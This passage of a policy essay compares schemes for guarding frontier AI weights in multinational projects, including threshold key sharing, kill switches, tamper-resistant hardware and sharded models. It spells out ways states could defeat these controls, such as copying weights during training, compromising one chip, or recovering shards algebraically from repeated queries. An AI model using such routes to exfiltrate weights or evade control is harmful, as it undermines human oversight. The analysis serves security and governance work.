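How far giving every partner a copy spreads frontier weights depends on what the partners would have done otherwise. If nine governments each ran their own frontier project, there would also be nine sets of weights to protect, probably with worse security. The United States and China would each hold a frontier model with or without a joint lab, so giving both of them the joint model adds no new holder. Abecassis and colleagues argue that none of the bridge powers could sustain a frontier programme alone.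 If they are right, giving those countries the weights creates holders that would not otherwise exist. The damage from a leak also depends on how far the model is ahead of what anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put that gap at about four months in September 2026.

A partner may also release the model on purpose. Abecassis and colleagues count the wider spread of technology as an advantage of joint development. A single state faces few internal obstacles to keeping a model to itself, whereas members with different strategic interests would find it harder to keep withholding the model from everyone else. That is plausible, but it depends on who has the weights. If there is one copy and every member must agree to its release, withholding is easy because the most cautious member can block release. If each member has a copy, even the least cautious can publish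 the weights whatever the others think. The differing interests that Abecassis and colleagues welcome would then remove any collective control over who gets the model.

### Open release and Project Tapestry

Publishing the weights is the extreme form of sharing copies, since anyone can hold the model and nobody has custody of it. No partner can lose access, and none needs to be inspected, because there is nothing left to steal. However, the partners can no longer recall the model or monitor how people use it. Abecassis and colleagues predicted that national security agencies would strongly oppose open releases once the models became dangerous enough. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in mid-2026 and decided against it.

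The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is already moving towards a similar arrangement with Project Tapestry, which aims to train a frontier model across institutions in many countries. The participants are mostly companies, universities and research bodies, though some have state backing. India's principal scientific adviser has endorsed the project, and BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian developer, leads the country's part in it.

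*Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, the AI Alliance's account of a planning meeting in Paris in May 2026, describes a design in which each participating site receives a shared base model. The site trains the model further on its own data, which it never has to hand over, and can send back the resulting changes to the weights. The project reviews these changes, merges them into the base and sends out the improved version, and the cycle repeats. Each site can also keep its own version. Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, calls the aim "anti-capture" and told the meeting, "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you". He wants the architecture to protect members so that they don't have to rely on contracts.

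In most proposals for joint facilities, the partners train a model and then decide who gets it. Under Tapestry, every partner has a copy during training, because a site can't do its share of the work without the current weights. A partner that left after a dispute would therefore keep a recent copy. The other partners could refuse its later contributions, and the plans include a way to undo individual contributions, but the partners could not take the model back.

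Four sites in India, Australia and the United States tried this on a small scale in a first test completed on 1 September 2026. They trained shared models by exchanging only weights, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page. Halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training constant made the result about a third worse, so sites that want a good model have to exchange weights often. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one and finished its data early, after merging only a couple of its partner's updates. Partners with very unequal computing power may therefore learn less from each other than they hope.

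The project also tested whether further training on culturally specific material would fit a model to a particular society, which bears on the argument for sovereignty. The training changed how the model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. This is one early test, and better methods may follow, but a government that wants the weights so it can give the model its own country's values may find that having them isn't enough.

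The project has not settled who will hold the base model in the long run. Its project page promises "One base model, many owners" but names neither a custodian nor a licence for the base weights. In its launch announcement, the AI Alliance spoke of building the shared base openly. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical website says the project will begin with an existing open-weight model and plan a move to "consortium-owned base models" once it has enough computing power, data and experience. A consortium that owns the weights could publish them or restrict them to members. The choice matters little for security for now, because the first model the project trains from scratch, due at the end of 2026, will be small. The project would attempt frontier scale in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it has the money and chips.

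### Export law

A host that sends weights to eight partners exports them eight times, and its own law may forbid this. In January 2025, the United States issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would have just exceeded this threshold. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls. It made exceptions for companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries, and it did not apply to published weights or to closed models weaker than the best published one.

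On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it. An allied project could have operated under the rule, since most of the likely partners were on the list of 18. A joint lab with China would have needed a licence to send its weights to Beijing, and Washington was very unlikely to grant one.

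China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, under which a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. Foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or an API. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the list is final, anyone exporting a listed technology must register first, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

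The American rule and the Chinese draft both leave remote use unregulated and restrict published weights less than secret ones. Both place the heaviest burden on sending a secret model to a chosen recipient abroad, which Belfield's licensing scheme requires. A host could therefore find it legally simpler to keep the only copy, or to publish the model, than to give it to eight friendly governments.

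Partners could negotiate an exemption from export licensing. In August 2024 the US State Department exempted much of US defence trade with Australia and Britain from individual licences, after both countries had brought their export controls close to the American ones, but it kept a list of technologies that still needed approval. A joint facility would need a similar exemption in its founding treaty, and the weights would have to stay off any such list. Otherwise the host's licensing office could decide, case by case, which partners received the model they had paid for.

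## Splitting the weights so that no partner holds a usable copy

If one country keeps the weights, the others depend on it, and if every country has them, each can do what it likes with the model. The research organisation Forethought hopes to avoid both problems by splitting the encrypted weights among the partners.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought published the plan in January 2026 and called it "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Governments founded Intelsat in the 1960s to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. The new body would have nine founders, five of which (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the chip industry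 can't do without them. The plan is unusually concrete, though its author describes it as work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics.

Under the custody rules, if it proves technically feasible, the project encrypts the weights, gives each founder a part, and decrypts them only when two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agree. Half of the computing capacity is in the United States and half in the other founders' territory. The leaders of all nine countries have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought includes both the encryption and the switches to guard against defection by the United States, for example if the American government takes full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI.

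The other founders would need that protection because the voting rules favour the United States. It would own 52% of the equity and have the same share of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty attached to the plan omits the requirement for founders' agreement. The other eight founders would together own 15%, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale, partly to companies, which get no votes. If companies bought all of it and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could release the weights by itself. An encryption key that takes six founders to rebuild would prevent this under any voting rule, but the draft treaty has no clause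 about the key or the kill switches either.

In the online discussion of the plan, one commenter called it a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, which the commenter said would hold 67% of the votes. That is the combined share of all nine founders, and under the six-founder rule the Five Eyes would need at least one more country. The commenter's broader objection is harder to answer, because China and most of the world would have little say and so little reason to accept the arrangement. Another commenter mentioned the failed Baruch Plan for atomic energy and suggested that the race the new plan is meant to prevent has already begun.

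In the discussion of the 2025 report *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one reader thought that a project with many member countries would find it hard or impossible to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might be reason enough not to have one. Someone defending the report suggested limiting the membership, requiring strong security, and giving the founders encrypted chunks of the weights. They also argued that some spread might be good, because it would keep power from concentrating in one place. Restricting access to the weights would be a departure from the original Intelsat, which shared all of its technical information with its members.

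### Kill switches

A kill switch is safer if the chips need a signal to keep running than if they need a signal to stop, because a host that has seized the building can easily block a stop signal by cutting the cable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an attached security processor that can require a regularly renewed operating licence. If the founders stopped renewing the licences, the chips would stop. Cutting the cable would not help the host, which would have to break into the chips themselves to keep them running.

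The founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to stop the machines. If any one member could stop them, a quarrel between two could shut down a project that all nine had paid for. If six had to agree, the United States and three friendly governments could keep the chips running against the wishes of the other five.

Forethought doubts that the US government would accept the switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own fixed fraction of the chips. If those fractions followed the founders' equity, the eight smaller founders could together destroy 15 of every 67 chips, or 22%. Neither version affects chips that a country owns outside the project, so the switches achieve little unless the weights also stay locked.

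### How six founders out of nine can share a key

Forethought suggests protecting the weights with threshold secret sharing, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, rather than cutting the file into nine pieces. If the file were cut up, each founder could read a ninth of the model, and losing one piece would damage it permanently. With secret sharing, the project encrypts the whole file with a random key, which is a large number, and the founders split only the key. The encrypted file can be stored anywhere.

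Shamir's method hides the key in a polynomial. To require six founders, the project uses a polynomial of degree five whose constant term is the key, k:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The other coefficients are random. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number p, meaning that only the remainder after division by p counts. Founder 1 receives the value f(1), founder 2 receives f(2), and so on up to f(9). Two points determine a straight line, and in the same way six points determine a polynomial of degree five. Any six founders can therefore work out f(0), which is the key. For founders 1 to 6, the formula is

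k = 6f(1) − 15f(2) + 20f(3) − 15f(4) + 6f(5) − f(6)

Suppose p is 101, the key is 42, and the random coefficients are 17, 5, 60, 33 and 8. The first six founders then hold the numbers 64, 47, 12, 66, 49 and 90. The formula gives 384 − 705 + 240 − 990 + 294 − 90 = −867, and adding 101 nine times gives the key, 42. A real key would have dozens of digits, but the calculation is the same.

Suppose founder 6 refuses to cooperate. The other five can work out only that k = 31 − f(6). Since f(6) is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so is the key. The five therefore learn nothing about the key, however much computing power they have. Any four founders can block decryption by refusing, because only five would remain. For example, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could together stop the Five Eyes countries from decrypting the weights.

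Splitting the key also protects the stored file much better against theft. If nine founders each hold a full copy, and each copy has an independent 5% risk of theft a year, the chance that at least one is stolen in a year is 37%. A thief who wants the split key needs six shares, and at the same 5% risk the chance that six or more founders have theirs stolen in one year is about one in a million. The real risk would be higher, since the founders might all store their shares in the same flawed device. They can limit it by periodically issuing new shares of the same key, which makes the old ones useless. Up to three founders can also lose their shares by accident without locking everyone out.

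Each founder has an equal say in using the key, however much equity it owns. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 don't include the United States, so its partners could decrypt the model without it. That would help them if the United States withdrew, provided they had enough chips, but it also gives Washington a reason to reject the scheme. The project could meet that objection by splitting the key into two numbers that add up to it. The United States would hold one, and the other eight founders would share the other with a threshold of five. Decryption would still take six founders, but the United States would have to be one of them, so it could lock out all the others.

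### The running model

A split key protects a model only while the model is in storage. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the arithmetic of inference needs direct access to the weights' values. Once six founders agree to deploy a model, some machine has to rebuild the key, decrypt the file and load the weights into memory, and whoever controls that machine can try to copy the weights. A founder that changes its mind can withhold its share the next time the key is needed, but this doesn't remove any copies already made.

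The weights are exposed even earlier, during training. The chips use and update them at every step, so with ordinary methods the finished model exists in readable form before anyone can encrypt it. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States, the country the encryption is meant to restrain. The other founders would have to trust that nobody there had kept a copy from the last day of training.

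The split key would still be useful for backups, for files in transit between sites, and for a finished model that the founders consider too dangerous to deploy. To protect a model in use, the founders would have to compute on the weights without decrypting them, decrypt them only inside chips that do not release them, or divide the model so that nobody ever has all of it.

### Computing on encrypted data

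Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read it. A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so a data centre could in principle run a model that its operators could not read.

In practice, running a large model on encrypted data is far too slow. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. On a single Nvidia B200 chip, the first token of the answer took 241 seconds, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds it takes without encryption. Eight chips reduced the time to 43 seconds. The process is slow partly because the encryption allows only a few basic operations, so the programmers have to approximate everything else with polynomials. Each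 encrypted number can also go through only a limited number of multiplications before the system has to refresh it, which takes a lot of computation. This prompt required 5,890 refreshes.

This result meets only part of the founders' needs, because Cerium encrypts the user's query but leaves the weights readable on the server. A defence ministry could use such a system to question a joint model without showing its questions to the host, but the host could still copy the model. Encrypting the weights as well would take more space. Llama3-8B's weights take up 112 terabytes in the format this arithmetic requires, and Jayashankar and colleagues shrank them to about one terabyte by exploiting repetition in the way they pack unencrypted values. Encrypted weights would presumably not shrink in the same way, and a model with a trillion weights is 125 times the size. The answers would also be encrypted,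 so six founders would have to cooperate to decrypt each one.

Encrypted inference is quickly getting faster. An earlier system would have taken an estimated 13,271 seconds to do the same task on four older Nvidia chips. Cerium takes 155 seconds on four of the same chips, which makes it 86 times faster. But another improvement of that size would still leave encrypted inference more than a hundred times slower than ordinary inference.

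The founders could also use secure multiparty computation, in which each holds a random-looking share of every weight and they calculate together by exchanging messages. Jayashankar and colleagues cite a system that combined this with homomorphic encryption and took 91 seconds on a local network to run BERT-Base, a very small language model by current standards. Nine founders spread over four continents would wait much longer for each other's messages.

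### Chips that won't release the weights

If the weights have to be readable somewhere, they could be readable only inside a chip whose contents nobody can read from outside. Before sending its share of the key, each founder would require cryptographic proof of what code the chip was running. The chip would rebuild the key internally, without any person seeing it, then decrypt the weights and return only the model's answers.

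*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes several ways to tie weights to hardware. The weakest uses trusted execution environments, the sealed areas that some chips already have. A stronger method uses small physical differences between chips as fingerprints, so that the weights work correctly only on the matching chip. In the strongest, a manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the transistors. This would help inspectors, who could count the chips much as they count fuel rods. However, the factory's design files would contain the weights, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which Forethought leaves out of the founding group. The founders would also need new chips each time they corrected the model.

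Existing sealed areas are not secure enough to protect weights from a state. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a security agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, concludes that they were not designed for sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. Even the most advanced versions rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The hardware vendor also manages the keys by default. Since the main vendors are American, the other founders would be relying on an American company to keep the weights from the American government.

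Gekker and colleagues want engineers to develop a secure weight module (SWM), a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computing on them internally. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an intruder could use to copy the weights. The weights would sit in memory that can be written only once, with no path out of the module. If someone tried to open the module, it would detect the attempt and erase its secrets. The aim is to run less than 10% slower than normal. Leading firms estimate that developing resistance to tampering by states would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

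Gekker and colleagues intend the module partly for international verification, but it would leave two gaps in a joint project. A user could still train an imitation of the model on its answers, which the researchers call an open problem. The module is also designed for inference, so the weights would have to come from a training cluster without the same protection.

Other researchers have tried to protect models on ordinary hardware by disguising the weights and using a small sealed area to correct for the disguise. Wang, Guan and colleagues say in *SLIM* that earlier schemes were either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and propose one intended to be both secure and fast. Another approach, discussed in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), is to protect the whole building instead of the chip.

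Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the proposal that Aarne and Petrie examine, could cover training as well. Every AI chip in the project would have a security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. These processors might be able to stop the weights from moving to any chip without one. If this worked, a host could not move the model onto its other chips, even if it owned the building.

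The protection would fail if an attacker compromised a single chip. Aarne and Petrie note that evading limits on training would take many compromised chips, whereas extracting a model may take only one. They suggest that inspectors thoroughly test about one in every thousand finished devices. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of them, but the chance would fall to 0.1% if there were only one. They also propose cameras in the factories, independent testing of every processor, and random allocation of finished devices so that a saboteur could not steer a bad chip to a chosen customer. Even with random allocation, a bad chip would have roughly an even chance of going to the United States, because half of the project's capacity would be there.

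The founders would also have to trust whoever designed the security processor. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. Rival blocs could each design a processor and put both in every device, and the device would lock itself if their outputs disagreed. Or each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be strong. In Forethought's project, the other founders could design the enclosures for the American data centres. That seems more promising than asking them to trust an American product. But it would take years, and nobody has yet shown that such an enclosure can withstand a state that owns the building.

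### Giving each party only some of the layers

Large models already run across many chips. In pipeline parallelism, one machine holds the first few layers of the network and passes its results to a machine that holds the next few, and so on. If the machines belong to different parties, no party needs to hold the whole model, even while it is running.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, try to make splitting the weights secure. They work for Pluralis Research, which wants large groups of strangers to train models together and share the income. With splitting alone, a stranger could join, save the layers they received, leave, and return under another name to receive different ones. By repeating this for long enough, they would almost certainly collect every layer.

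One solution is to keep changing the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers the same. For example, a model with two stages might multiply its input by 6 and then by 5, which multiplies it by 30 overall. Doubling the first number and halving the second gives 12 and 2.5. Later, multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives 120 and 0.25. Each pair still multiplies to 30, but a thief who took the first stage after one change and the second stage after the next would have 12 and 0.25, which multiply to 3.

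The real system uses large random matrices instead of single numbers. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by the weight matrix V and the next begins by multiplying by U. The first stage generates a random invertible matrix T and sends it to the second. The first replaces V with VT, the second replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T. The combined effect is unchanged because VT × T⁻¹U = VU. To fit together stages from different times, a thief would need the product of all the random matrices used in between. New participants must wait two rounds before they receive a stage, which stops a thief from leaving and rejoining between consecutive changes.

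In a transformer, the design behind most language models, data also take a shortcut around each block of calculations. This shortcut ties each stage's weights to the changes on both sides of that stage. A thief therefore has to get every stage within three consecutive rounds and can't assemble the model one pair at a time.

Long and colleagues tested the method on small models:

| Test | Models | Result |
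|---|---|---|
| Does the finished model still work? | Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion weights), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | After 10,000 changes, almost no difference in its predictions |
| What does it cost to run? | Llama 3.2 (1 billion), one change every 30 seconds | About 3% more latency, 0.1% more bandwidth, 10% more chip memory |
| Does training still work? | Three sizes of GPT-2 | Final error within 0.01 of normal training; 1.6% more time |
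| Can a thief repair mismatched stages? | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | At least 60% of the computation of training from scratch |

The first result depends on each participant keeping a high-precision version of its own stage on disk and applying the changes to that. In the low-precision formats that models usually run in, rounding errors build up with each change until the model is useless. The training result was for random rotations and reflections of the data, which don't stretch it. Transforms that stretched the data more than slightly made training worse.

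To test the security, Long and colleagues took all the layers of the Llama model, scrambled them differently, and stitched them together. The stitched model predicted text about as badly as one with random weights. They then retrained it to a perplexity of 20, meaning it was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. This took at least 60% of the computation needed to bring a new model to the same level. But a perplexity of 20 is a modest target, and the model is roughly a thousandth the size of a trillion-weight model. Restoring a stolen frontier model to full strength could take a quite different share of the computation needed to train a new one.

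### Sharding among states

The method assumes that any attacker controls a tiny fraction of the machines. For a transformer, the chance of collecting every stage is approximately

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

where p is the attacker's fraction of the machines, R is the number of copies of each stage, S is the number of stages, and T is the number of rounds. Take 20 stages with ten copies each, and a million rounds, which is about a year at one every 30 seconds. An attacker with a thousandth of the machines has less than one chance in a trillion trillion. The approximation doesn't work for an attacker with half of the machines, but the exact formula does. If the system assigned the stages at random, that attacker would almost certainly receive all 20 within 90 seconds. The United States would have half of the machines in Forethought's project.

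States don't join a treaty under false names, however, so the founders could assign the stages permanently. They could also copy the six-of-nine rule. The project would divide the model into 126 pieces, one for each possible group of four founders, and give each piece to all four members of its group. Any six founders would then have every piece between them, and any five would lack exactly one. This is much weaker than Shamir's method, in which five shares reveal nothing, because five founders would have more than 99% of the model and could probably train a replacement for the missing piece at modest cost. Even a single founder would have 44% of the pieces. Long and colleagues recognise that an attacker with most of the weights might retrain the rest, but they did not measure the cost.

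The changing weights would still help against spies. Someone who stole Canada's pieces in March and Japan's in June would have two sets that didn't fit together. But if the same text passes through the model on both occasions, and the thief sees the intermediate results each time, simple algebra can recover the missing matrix. For the one-billion-weight Llama, a little over 2,000 tokens of repeated text would in principle be enough. Long and colleagues consider this impractical for an anonymous participant and easy to prevent. A partner state would find it easier to try, since it would have the right to query the model and a site that runs part of it.

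The 60% repair cost would deter most volunteers but not most governments. Based on Belfield's estimate of the cost of a frontier training run in 2024, the repair would cost $6 million to $60 million, and a government might be willing to pay many times that. But repairing the model would require running a large cluster of chips for some time, which inspectors are far more likely to notice than a copied file. If the 60% figure held for large models, sharding would make stealing a model about as hard to hide as training one in secret.

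The founders would have to adjust their treaty to benefit from this. Forethought's draft requires approval only for training above 10²⁷ operations, so a partner could repair a model that originally took 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations to train and stay just below the limit.

Distance would also delay answers. Long and colleagues ran their tests as simulations on single machines, without real networks or attacks that exploit timing. If a model were divided among the nine founders, the data for each token would have to travel roughly the circumference of the Earth. In optical fibre that takes at least a fifth of a second, so an answer of a thousand tokens would take more than three minutes. The system could keep its chips busy by working on many answers at once, but this wouldn't shorten the wait for each user.

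Sharding also hinders safety work. Long and colleagues concede that their method prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and suggest that the participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour instead. That may be acceptable for a commercial service, but a joint project would also want to look inside the model, for instance to check whether one partner's engineers had trained it to favour their own government. Forethought's draft treaty requires extensive testing before a model counts as safe. The founders could assemble a complete copy for testing, but it would have to be in some country, and the testers would have access to the whole model.

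## The case that joint control only moves the contest

Every custody scheme so far leaves someone able to use the model against the other partners, whether the host, a licence holder, or whoever controls the machine that decrypts the weights. Some sceptics would say no design can fix this, because the partners would use the finished model to carry on their rivalry.

### The argument in steps

The argument needs four premises:

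1. The partners' veto covers training runs in the joint facility, but not what anyone does with the model afterwards.
2. A partner that wants the finished weights can get them.
3. Whoever has the weights can run and alter the model elsewhere, without the others' consent and with far less computation than the original training took.
4. The partners have chips and skilled staff of their own outside the facility.

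Partners that distrust each other will therefore keep competing, but over who holds the trained model and what they turn it into, instead of over who can train the best one.

Each custody scheme targets a different premise of this argument. Keeping the only copy in the facility is meant to stop partners from getting the weights, and may work for all of them except the host. Under Belfield's licensing plan, partners do get the weights, but international inspectors would follow the model to each licence holder, so control would not end with training. With a split key, a partner that has the file can't run it until six of the nine founders agree to decrypt it. None of the schemes takes away the chips and staff that partners have at home.

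Goldstein and Salib's plan for separate American and Chinese versions is compatible with all four premises. Their joint lab, which they call OpenSeek in Lawfare, would produce two versions that start to diverge as soon as the joint training ends. The plan deliberately moves the contest and relies on the new one being safer because both countries start from the same model and have about the same number of chips to run it on.

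The sceptical argument shows that rivalry survives joint training, but to conclude that joint control achieves nothing, a sceptic also has to show that this rivalry is about as dangerous as the race it replaced. Two governments that adapt the same model at least know what the other started with, while two governments that train in secret have to guess.

### Halting frontier training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would rather nobody trained the dangerous model at all. Its researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which the United States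 and China would lead a coalition to halt frontier training everywhere, possibly for decades. Aaron Scher also co-wrote, with Lisa Thiergart, the study that suggested confining the weights to a closely watched data centre.

Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the alternatives to a halt and reject it. They argue that nobody, including an international body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. But they leave room for a joint project later, since one possible condition for lifting the halt is a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution.

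They argue for stopping early partly because, once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which takes much more intrusive inspection. If nobody trains such a model, governments don't have to guard its weights.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a hundredth of the number needed to train a trillion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. The approval requirement resembles the veto in a joint facility, but it would apply in every member's data centres.

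Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't recall weights that are already public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations in training, and anyone could download many of them. Their proposal would let people keep running these models but would cap further training of any existing model at 10²³ operations. That cap still allows a good deal of modification. For example, fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is too few for the owner to have to report it.

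The limit on chips is much stricter. Within 120 days, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. Companies could keep their chips and go on selling access to existing models, while inspectors checked that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. The custody schemes leave one premise alone, that a partner can use its own chips in private. Under the draft, a partner would still have chips but could not lawfully use many of them that way.

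Limits on computation would not work for long if research continued. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, better AI chips, and training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the halt last. The restriction might also cover Project Tapestry and the work of Long and colleagues on dividing a model among many owners, so governments that wanted both a halt and a divided model would probably need an exemption.

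A halt would move the contest too. In a follow-up post, MIRI considers what could go wrong if some countries stayed out. Members could secretly send research there, specialists could emigrate, and an outside country could develop a more capable model than any member has. MIRI's answer relies mainly on the coalition's control of the chip supply, because the chips outsiders already own would gradually wear out. Members would also threaten to arrest researchers who went abroad to do banned work, and the treaty would permit sabotage or military strikes against data centres as a last resort. A government that thinks a joint facility is too hard to negotiate is unlikely to find a halt easier, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

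Like a slow joint facility, the halt would also make old weights more valuable, because the best secret model from before the halt could remain the best for years. None of the draft's fifteen articles is devoted to guarding such models. The dangerous file may also exist already. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed progress toward superintelligence much just by being run. Ten months later, the US government made Anthropic suspend Mythos 5 because of what foreign users might do with it, so at least one government already thinks it has to control the use of finished models.

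### One exclusive developer

An earlier paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposed banning everyone except one joint institution from training above the same limit of 10²⁴ operations. The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

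The consortium would be among the most secure places on Earth. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting it in a neutral country such as Singapore, keeping its computers off the internet, and dividing the work so that staff know only their own part. Staff would also accept monitoring of their private lives and non-compete clauses that stop them from doing similar work after they leave. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. But that project kept its secret much better from the public than from the Soviet Union, for which the project physicist Klaus Fuchs was spying.

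Members would at first get scientific results, such as new medicines, which the consortium can share without handing over a model. Sharing benefits this way is attractive, and it avoids the custody problem as long as members want only results. Hausenloy and colleagues also think members might later deploy general-purpose systems, and then someone would have to decide who holds the weights.

They concede that including more countries may make the consortium less secure, so they propose that many countries join the ban but few take part in the most advanced research. They think countries would still join without access to that research, for the economic benefits and the greater safety. That may be true of countries with no prospect of building frontier AI themselves. But China or the United States would hardly give up its own programme for a share of the benefits while the other's scientists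 worked inside the facility. Both would therefore need people there, and they are the two countries with the most chips to run a stolen copy of the weights.

*Taking control* (2023) combined the consortium with a global cap on training for everyone else, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offered a template for such a treaty. One critic, commenting online on a draft treaty with no exemption for the consortium, thought adding one would be a very bad idea. The critic argued that a cap is needed because nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and that an AI that escapes control is just as dangerous whether a company, an army or an international body built it. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is surely safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, but if it is high enough that nobody can be sure, the consortium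 shouldn't exceed it either. The critic also thought people could accept a rule with no exceptions, but not one that lets a supposedly more responsible group build what everyone else must not.

The safety half of this objection is strong if the danger lies entirely in the technology, but weaker if the danger also depends on haste, because a developer without competitors can stop after a bad test without being overtaken. The political half seems overstated. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members, yet nearly every country has joined it. But the members that agreed to go without weapons got something in return, including help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks, and four countries outside the treaty built weapons.

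### Rivals in the same building

Belfield favours joint projects but would exclude China, because he considers the risk of espionage and model theft unacceptably high. Rivals have worked together at CERN and on the International Space Station, but he points out that those projects had little military use, whereas frontier AI may be a vital strategic asset. He ranks even an allied project below a purely national one for security, though above it for legitimacy, safety and the chance of keeping the peace.

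His objection is less serious for the weights than it first appears. In a lab like OpenSeek, both countries are supposed to get the model, so neither has to steal it. Shutting China out would not remove its motive for theft, since an outsider has no lawful way to get the model. The objection is stronger for know-how. Engineers who help train a frontier model can take home what they learn about the data and methods, and guarding the weights would not prevent that. A partner could then use its own chips to train a successor that its rivals had never seen, unless the project also had an effective ban on outside training.

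### What leaky control still buys

Defenders of joint control can accept that the weights may leak and still argue that the project is worth having. Forethought wants an international project to have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A stolen copy becomes outdated, so the project may keep some of its lead after a theft.

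How much time joint control gains depends on how well the ban on outside training holds. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a secret project with a tenth of the facility's computing power could match today's joint model in about two years, and one with a hundredth in a little over four. A stolen copy of the joint model could shorten that time if it were good enough to help with AI research. In that case, joint control would gain the least time when the models are most powerful, which is also when the partners would most want to pause.

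Shared knowledge is a more durable benefit. Belfield notes that a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run will start, how long it will last, how much computing power it needs and which datasets it uses. It could also show outsiders edited risk assessments and test results to reassure them that it was not preparing a surprise. If a partner then stole the model, the others would know roughly what it had taken, and could use their own access to find the software flaws the model can exploit and start repairing them. Nobody can prepare that way for a model a rival has trained in secret. Heavy fine-tuning by the thief would make this knowledge less useful, but probably not worthless.

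Joint control may also leave inspectors with fewer places to watch. In the discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, someone argued that countries inside a multinational project have less reason to build their own frontier AI, and perhaps to publish it. Fewer national projects would mean fewer large clusters and fewer sets of weights. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of finding a rival training programme, but a much poorer chance of finding a small group of chips running a stolen model. This is consistent with the sceptics' claim that the contest moves, but running stolen models on a few hidden chips is a smaller contest than a race between national programmes.

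### Three facts in dispute

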